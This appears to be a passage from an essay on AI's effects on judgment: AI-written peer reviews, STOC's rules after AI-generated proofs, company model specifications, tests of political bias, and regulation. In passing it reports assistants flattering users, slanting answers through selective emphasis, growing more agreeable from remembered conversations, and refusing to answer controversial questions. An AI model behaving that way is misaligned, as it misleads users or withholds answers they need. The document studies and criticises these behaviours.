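Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector. The detector puts each review into one of five categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated. Emi tested it on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) independently tested Pangram's detector in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had AI models polish them, expand on their main points or write new ones from scratch. The detector caught 98.3 per cent of the reviews that AI had written from scratch and flagged none of the human ones. But it also classed 3.1 per cent of the human reviews that AI had only polished as AI-generated.

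That error alone can't explain much of the total. Even if all the other ICLR reviewers had used AI for polishing, about 19 per cent of the reviews would still have been AI-generated. A review is harder to classify when the reviewer jots down her own points and has an assistant turn them into prose, because almost none of the words are hers but the judgment may be. Saha and colleagues warn that the 21 per cent probably includes some partly human reviews.

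Abdulhai and colleagues, whose essay and editing studies found that AI can change what a text argues, also examined these reviews. They chose about 9,000 papers, each with one human and one AI-generated review, and used GPT-4o to label the strengths and weaknesses each review mentioned. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and the human ones 4.13. The abstract describes the AI scores as a full point higher, but the averages in the results differ by only 0.3.

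The reviews also differed in what they covered. Human reviews were 32 per cent more likely than AI-generated ones to praise a paper's clarity, 58 per cent more likely to criticise its clarity and 32 per cent more likely to discuss the relevance of the research. AI-generated reviews were 136 per cent more likely to mention reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84 per cent more likely to mention whether a method would work at a larger scale. These percentages are relative, so they can make the differences sound bigger than they are. People praised clarity in 17 per cent of their reviews, which implies roughly 12 or 13 per cent for AI-generated ones.

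### Who hands over a review?

Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI-generated reviews went to better papers, but it doesn't control for differences between the reviewers. Those who had AI write their reviews may have been less experienced or in more of a hurry, and might have given higher scores even without AI. Someone who has barely read a paper is also unlikely to complain that it was hard to follow. And some reviewers may have chosen the score themselves and used the assistant only to write the text. Emi found that scores rose with the amount of AI involvement and concluded that reviewers were outsourcing their judgment, but these explanations would also fit that pattern.

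Length could explain part of the difference in criteria, since AI-generated reviews tend to be longer and so have more room for remarks about reproducibility and scale. But length can't explain why these reviews mentioned clarity less. The labelling may also have contributed, if GPT-4o detects a point more easily in tidy AI prose than in a person's terse notes. Randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without an assistant would separate most of these possibilities.

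Abdulhai and colleagues say that AI has begun to change the criteria researchers use. Their evidence shows what the AI-generated reviews mentioned, but not that people who write their own reviews now care less about clarity, or that authors have stopped expecting them to care.

Authors complained in public about AI-generated reviews, and ICLR replied that reviewers must disclose any use of a language model and take responsibility for what it produces. This reaction suggests that people still expect reviewers to do their own judging. That could change if authors start writing for the reviews they get, adding a section on scale and explaining their work less carefully. Comparing human-written reviews from one year to the next would show whether this is happening.

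### Correct proofs that nobody could explain

People in mathematics and theoretical computer science deliberately changed the rules for judging reasoning, and errors were not the main reason. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its AI models, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is out of practical reach. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

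The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs seemed to have been understood by any human yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Gasarch (2026) reported in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that most of the papers, perhaps all, were hard even for experts to read.

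Experts did come to understand the proof. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson describes how Moshkovitz studied it with an OpenAI model and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. About a month after the release, she was lecturing on it. Some of the difficulty was bad writing, since a colleague of Gasarch's asked Claude for a clearer version and got one. But few of the 372 results will get that much attention from people with that much expertise.

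Until AI could prove hard theorems, anyone who proved one almost certainly understood it, so nobody needed to test for understanding separately. Now a person can use AI to produce a correct proof without understanding it.

### A video with every paper

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had already announced new rules for 2027 by late September, before OpenAI released these proofs. Its programme committee explains that AI has made it much easier to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. STOC gives these reasons for the main changes:

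| Rule | Committee's reason |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions | The committee can't properly discuss a flood of papers |
| Submissions carry their authors' names | Authors should be willing to stand behind their work, and conflicts of interest are easier to avoid |
| Submissions are public | Authors will send finished papers, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality |
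| An author explains the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes | The authors should understand the result and be able to present it |
| Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it | It can help with research, writing and checking |

The committee was worried that speakers at the conference might not be able to answer basic questions about their own papers. People go there to learn about new work, and a talk is little use to them if the speaker can't explain it.

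The STOC instructions say that an author must appear on screen in the video and give the talk themselves, although AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. They could therefore reject a correct proof of an important theorem because its author can't explain it.

The 99 committee members adopted the rules by a vote after long argument, and describe them as experiments. Despite the limit on submissions, STOC lists 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years and slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought likely. There might have been more without the rules.

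The rules also have drawbacks. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog Gasarch shares with Lance Fortnow, supports naming authors and predicts that the video will discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. But it raises the concern that judging talks will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers and let in unconscious bias. STOC only began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2023.

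Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, doubts that disclosure achieves anything. He asks what a reviewer should do with the information if admitting to AI use doesn't count against a paper, since authors are responsible for mistakes and reviewers should look for them either way. One possible answer is that researchers can learn from disclosures how their colleagues actually use AI, and norms depend on what people believe others do.

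### What a job candidate has to show

Hiring may matter more than any conference, because young researchers need to do work that will get them hired. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) endorses a statement in which a group of theory faculty make two proposals. Departments should consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, alongside any number of earlier ones. They should also test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands those works, for example by having her explain them at a blackboard. Fortnow points out that departments were counting papers instead of reading them long before AI, and wonders why it took AI to make anyone put quality first.

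Fortnow also describes a custom that AI may already be undermining. Referees in computer science write the most positive letter they can without lying, and readers infer the referee's doubts from what is missing, much as they would with Grice's letter about the philosophy student. That works only if the referee chose what to leave out. Fortnow says many letters now seem to be AI-generated, which makes omissions harder to interpret. One reader commented that he would take such a letter as a sign that the referee didn't think the candidate worthy, and ignore it. This is only one comment, but a new norm could grow from inferences like it.

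Some mathematicians want to change what earns credit. Thirty-two of them met at Harvard in October 2026, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that the profession stop primarily valuing being first to prove a result, particularly where AI can supply the argument with little work. It recommends more credit for clear exposition, including turning a verified AI proof into something people can read. It also says that authors whose roles aren't clearly divided should collectively understand their paper in detail, and that authors remain responsible for a paper even if it passes automated checks.

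Standards for writing have loosened elsewhere. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announces that a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, which banned AI-generated text in papers for 2026, will allow it for 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility. Like STOC, the conference now gives more weight to who takes responsibility for a paper than to who wrote its text.

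### An old expectation with a new test

Researchers expected each other to understand their own papers long before AI, so STOC's video rule mostly enforces an old norm. But a correct proof no longer counts as sufficient evidence of understanding. Here, reliable models led people to defend the norm of understanding one's reasons, whereas Hila predicts that it will erode as models become more reliable. People defended it, though, because they expected some authors to ignore it.

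Theoretical computer scientists are also an unusual community. They meet in person, can question each other in detail, and mostly chose the field because they enjoy understanding things. They have committees that can set an entry requirement, while a town whose residents repeat an assistant's figures about rent control does not.

Even among these researchers, a vote by 99 people, a statement by some faculty and a meeting of 32 don't establish what everyone else expects. FOCS, the field's other leading conference, is surveying its community until 4 January 2027. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) asks which of the conference's traditional goals, from selecting the best work to spreading understanding, should remain priorities. It asks people what they want, but a norm in Bicchieri's sense also depends on what they think their colleagues demand of them.

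The decisions on papers will be more revealing. According to its call for papers, STOC will notify authors on 1 February 2027. If the committee rejects a correct and important result because its authors couldn't explain it, other researchers will have much better reason to believe that the standard has changed.

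## What can developers, platforms and institutions do?

Most people who repeat an assistant's answer will never have to explain it to a committee, so a lot depends on how companies design and test assistants. The usual test checks whether each statement in a single answer is true. It can't detect most of the effects described so far, because these show up only when someone compares many answers or looks at what people do afterwards.

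A fact-checker would give an assistant full marks for accurate answers on rent control whether half or nearly all of them opened with the loss of supply. Detecting a slant also takes many answers. If the assistant had no preference, chance alone could put the share opening this way between 40 and 60 per cent in a sample of 100, but only between about 47 and 53 per cent in a sample of 1,000. A true share of 55 per cent would usually be missed in the smaller sample and detected in the larger one.

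| Test | What it can find | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Check each statement | False claims | Slant, sameness and reliance |
| Make the same request from opposed viewpoints | Better help for one side | The answer to someone who states no view |
| Ask one question many times, of several assistants | A usual slant, or a lack of variety | Whether readers are affected |
| Let people use an assistant, then take it away | Lost skills and changed habits | What people expect of each other |

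### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Under the Spec, a model should also approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask it to take a side, but it shouldn't take one merely because it thinks they would like that.

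The previous edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), barred the model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, and counted "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering. Latent bias doesn't clearly break that rule, because an answer can lean one way without anyone having an agenda. A separate default, under which the model should describe significant views fairly and give the strongest arguments for each, came closer to covering latent bias.

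The new edition also warns against too much intervention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its statement that a model undermines someone's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention what they might regret, but the user decides whether to send it. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases.

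Memory is a hard case. Under the new Spec, the model should use past conversations to understand a person's preferences, but in the Penn State study such conversations made most models more agreeable. A model would have to learn that the tenant likes short answers without also learning that she likes good news about rent control. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so the document is evidence of the behavior the company wants, which users may not always get.

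Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) comes close to banning paltering. It says Claude shouldn't create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking, but accepts reliance that the person would endorse if they thought about it. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn to write it.

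The constitution compares trust in AI with trust in a good doctor or an encyclopaedia. People can reasonably depend on a source they can't check, as long as it is reliable and they would trust it less if it weren't. Shaw and Nave's experiments suggest that the second condition often fails, since people who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. An assistant can't meet that condition by being accurate, because the condition depends on how users would react if the assistant became less reliable.

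### Testing for even-handedness

Anthropic has reported a test of political bias for each of its models since February 2025. The test pairs requests from opposite sides of a topic, such as one for an essay arguing that a health law worked and one for an essay arguing that it failed. A language model then grades the replies on whether they are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge the opposing view and whether the assistant refused.

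In November 2025 Anthropic published results for 1,350 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Scores for acknowledging the opposing view were far lower, at 46 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 28 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Companies have since replaced most of the models tested.

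That gap matters for public argument because an assistant can earn a perfect score for even-handedness by writing an equally good one-sided essay for everyone who asks. This is a legitimate service, and people who request such an essay know it is one-sided. But the score doesn't measure how the assistant answers someone who just asks whether rent control works.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own replies as well as its competitors'. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade the replies to a sample of 250 prompts. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. The choice of grader therefore affects the scores, and differences of two or three points between the leading models mean little.

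OpenAI built a different test around realistic conversations, using about 500 prompts that ranged from neutral to politically charged. It scored the replies on several kinds of bias, including covering one side more fully than another. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 was less biased than any of its earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. Most replies aren't about politics, however, so the rate among those that are could be much higher. The test also concentrated on American English and left out web search, where the choice of sources can introduce a slant.

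Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests for political bias as opaque, since outsiders can't tell how the companies developed them, whether they can be gamed or whether anyone has audited them. The criticism fits OpenAI better. Brookings notes that OpenAI gives no way to reproduce its work, whereas *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness* says Anthropic released its method for others to use. Brookings is right that the industry needs a shared standard that outsiders can apply.

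Independent tests also have problems. When Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, Grok scored further right than in earlier testing on one but as an "establishment liberal" on the other. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of conservative outlets but scored as liberal on the first quiz and left-wing on the second. An assistant's sources are therefore a poor guide to which way its answers lean. Few people ask chatbots to take political quizzes, and the quizzes can't show which facts a chatbot would choose in an ordinary answer.

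None of these tests measures what happens to users. A company could measure this by asking a random sample of consenting users, a week after a political conversation, to explain the issue in their own words and give the best argument against their view. It would need a comparison group of people who had looked up the issue some other way.

### Can an answer be neutral?

Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Brookings goes further and calls true neutrality unattainable. It draws on work by Stanford researchers, who argue that training text carries biases, that moderate positions are also political and that users bring their own political signals.

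A simpler argument would apply even to a model with no biases. A 300-word answer on rent control has to divide its words between the two sides somehow. Suppose 80 per cent of housing economists oppose rent control and 60 per cent of San Francisco's residents support it. The case for rent control would get 150 words if each side had equal space, 60 if space were divided in proportion to the economists' views and 180 if it were divided in proportion to the residents'. Each rule is defensible, and the facts about San Francisco don't settle which one to use.

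The 2025 Model Spec told the model to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance and evidence usually match, but in the 1920s the evidence for continental drift was stronger than its acceptance among geologists suggested. On moral questions, the Spec told the model to give context without taking a stance, except on fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery. Few people would object to that exception, but deciding which questions it covers requires a moral judgment.

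Some answers are still more slanted than others. Under any of the three rules, an answer that never mentions the tenants who could stay in their homes is worse than one that mentions them last. Developers can remove such errors without first agreeing on a perfect midpoint.

A chatbot can avoid choosing by refusing to answer, which Brookings lists among the remedies the Stanford researchers suggest. In Brookings' tests, Gemini consistently refused to answer the quizzes, while most of the other chatbots answered after one or two more requests. Refusing makes sense when someone asks a chatbot which party it prefers. But someone who asks what rent control does needs an answer, and the 2025 Model Spec counted refusing to engage with controversial topics as another form of steering.

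### Balance, rival answers or disclosure

A single balanced answer is the easiest remedy to use. It takes a minute to read, and the trial by Luettgau and colleagues suggests that ordinary answers teach people about as much as a web search. But if everyone receives the same answer, it adds no variety, and any mistake about what counts as balanced reaches all of them.

An assistant could instead show several competing answers, such as the case a tenants' union would make, the case a builder would make and the case for housing allowances. The models Kim and colleagues tested could produce much of this variety when asked, so the obstacle is their default behavior more than their ability. But several answers take longer to read, and someone still has to decide which positions to include. On vaccine safety, giving a weak position its own answer could make it look stronger than it is.

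Disclosure takes less space, and its value depends on what the assistant discloses. In the earlier example, a reader who heard four supporting findings and knew nothing about the other six ended up 94 per cent sure of a claim when she should have been 20 per cent sure. If the assistant added "six other studies of similar quality found the opposite", without describing them, an ideal reader would be 20 per cent sure. A vaguer label, such as "this answer may be biased", gives her a reason to be less sure, but doesn't show in which direction the answer is biased or by how much. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that vague warnings can also protect misconceptions.

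Specific disclosure therefore seems the best default for factual questions with mixed evidence, while rival answers seem better for questions about what a city should value. However, disclosure works only if the assistant can identify what it left out. It can count the studies in a review it has just read, but it may have no reliable record of which points its training made it less likely to mention.

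### Making people try first

An assistant can also respond with a question. The 2025 Model Spec gave the example of a user who asks whether to break up with a partner. In the good reply, the assistant asks when things began to feel different, and in the bad one it says "Honestly? Yes." Responding with a question suits a decision only the user can make. If someone asks how much San Francisco's landlords cut supply, the assistant should just give the figure.

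Experiments suggest that such designs can improve people's reasoning. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. They still followed some, though, and people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, so such designs may do least for those who rely on AI most.

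In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 204 participants to judge whether statements on divisive topics gave good reasons for their conclusions. People did better when the AI framed its explanation as a question about whether the conclusion followed than when it told them the answer. A sceptical neighbour might ask similar questions at a public meeting, but the experiment didn't test whether participants went on to ask them of each other.

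The strongest evidence that withholding answers protects a skill comes from the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, with nearly a thousand students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot got 48 per cent higher marks in practice sessions than students who practised without AI, but did 17 per cent worse in a later exam without the chatbot. Another group used a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of full solutions. Their practice marks were 127 per cent higher, and they did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

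A company that sells to the public may not want to make its product more demanding. Most people in the comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the flattering chatbot. Asking someone to think first is different from contradicting them, but a customer in a hurry may find either one annoying and switch to a competitor.

Institutions have more freedom because their members can't switch so easily. A school can choose the tutoring version for its pupils. A council can ask residents what they have seen in their own buildings before it shows them any summary of the evidence, so that the tenant tells the meeting about the three empty flats. The chair can ask speakers where a figure comes from, and accept "I don't know how they worked it out" as a respectable answer. These measures don't require a better assistant, and they directly affect what people expect of each other, which no chatbot setting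 can do. However, they take time, and a council that asks too much of speakers will mostly hear from confident ones.

### What European law covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European law mostly doesn't regulate AI text that is slanted but lawful. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that make general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested those models. The Act doesn't clearly require them to test whether a model shifts people's posts in one direction, or to disclose it if so. The makers of the largest models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's examples of these include illegal, false and discriminatory content, but an edit that makes a post slightly friendlier to gun control doesn't fit any of those categories.

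Two other parts of the Act come closer to applying. It classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which brings strict duties, but a tool for polishing posts isn't intended for that. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the Act might apply if researchers showed that these tools do influence voters. That seems optimistic, since the rule depends on what a system is for and not only on what it does. The Act also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Even with disclosure, readers couldn't tell from an AI label which way the text leans.

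The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to investigate and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Slanted editing on X or LinkedIn could count as such a risk, but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would accept this without evidence of harm. They also report that platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to support researchers' access to data, which makes that evidence harder to collect.

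Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI Act as not yet in force, which is out of date. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make the existing duties easier to enforce, but they don't create a duty to avoid slant, so the main argument stands. They could help indirectly if the Commission's evaluations found evidence of a bias that outside researchers had been unable to study.

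### Who decides what counts as slanted?

A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", limits US federal agencies to buying language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order does not cover what companies offer the public, but a company that wants federal contracts may prefer to train one model for everyone. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its even-handedness results while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

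The order shows why many people don't want governments to regulate slant. An official who enforces neutrality has to decide what counts as neutral, and can choose whatever definition suits the government. Brookings points out that the order's examples of ideological bias include the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that left these out of an answer about policing would satisfy the order but take a side on a question Americans still dispute. A later government could write a different list, and the same assistants would slant their answers the other way for hundreds of millions of people.

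So far the pressure seems to have had little effect. Brookings found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become more conservative in response to the change of government, and Grok's owner, Elon Musk, had his own reasons for changing it. In July 2025 a user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day a new version answered that the threat was low birth rates.

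Companies therefore still have some control over opinion when governments stay out, because an owner can change overnight what the company's assistant treats as the middle ground, without a vote or a court case. Competition limits this power, since people can leave an assistant they distrust, but they first have to notice that it has changed.

Rules about openness would give governments less power than rules about content. A law could require companies to publish the instructions they give their assistants, report results on a shared test with no pass mark, and let researchers study real answers. The American order already lets vendors meet some of its requirements by disclosing a model's instructions and evaluations. Because X had published the instructions for its "Explain this post" button, outside researchers could trace Grok's slant on abortion to a single line. Officials could still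 threaten a company whose scores they disliked, but everyone else could check those scores.
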